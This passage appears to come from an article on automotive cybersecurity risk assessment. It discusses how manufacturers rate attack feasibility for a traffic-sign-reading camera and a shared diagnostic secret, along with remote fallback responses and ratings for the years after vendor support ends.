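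The alternative is to assume high feasibility and design the product so that the risk is still acceptable. On the standard's example matrix, a highly feasible attack has a risk value of 3 even if the impact is moderate. If the organisation treats every risk rated 3 or higher, the impact must be negligible. The sign reader might meet this condition if it only displayed the limit and the driver set the speed, but the manufacturer would lose the automatic function. A stored map would preserve the function and make the attack harder, but someone who defeated both the camera and the map could still cause a severe accident.

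Breier and Hou use a similar approach for a diagnostic secret that all cars of one type share. Their three attack paths to the secret score 3, 8 and 8 points, so blocking the easiest one would leave feasibility high. Proving that the other two are difficult would take two separate evaluations. Breier and Hou instead replace the secret with certificates, so that the car stores only a public key, which is useless to a thief. The car's certificate check then needs protection.

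Designing for high feasibility is better where an attack could kill someone and the defence depends mainly on the time and expertise the attack requires. A margin is reasonable where the harm is less serious, or where removing the function would make the product less safe.

A manufacturer can also prepare a fallback, because developing a software update may take months, as Grimm notes. Grimm proposes responses that authorities approve in advance and the manufacturer activates remotely, such as cutting a car's internet connection. For the sign reader, the response could be switching to display only. The activation command needs strong protection, because an attacker who could forge it could switch off the function in every car.

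This fallback works only while somebody is monitoring attacks. If the manufacturer supports the car for 10 years and people drive it for 15, nobody will revise the rating during the last five. The final rating should therefore leave out any points that a publication could remove. For the patch, only the 4 points for access to the sign remain, so feasibility is high. If the camera can still raise the car's speed by itself, the manufacturer could use the last update to switch the camera permanently to display only.
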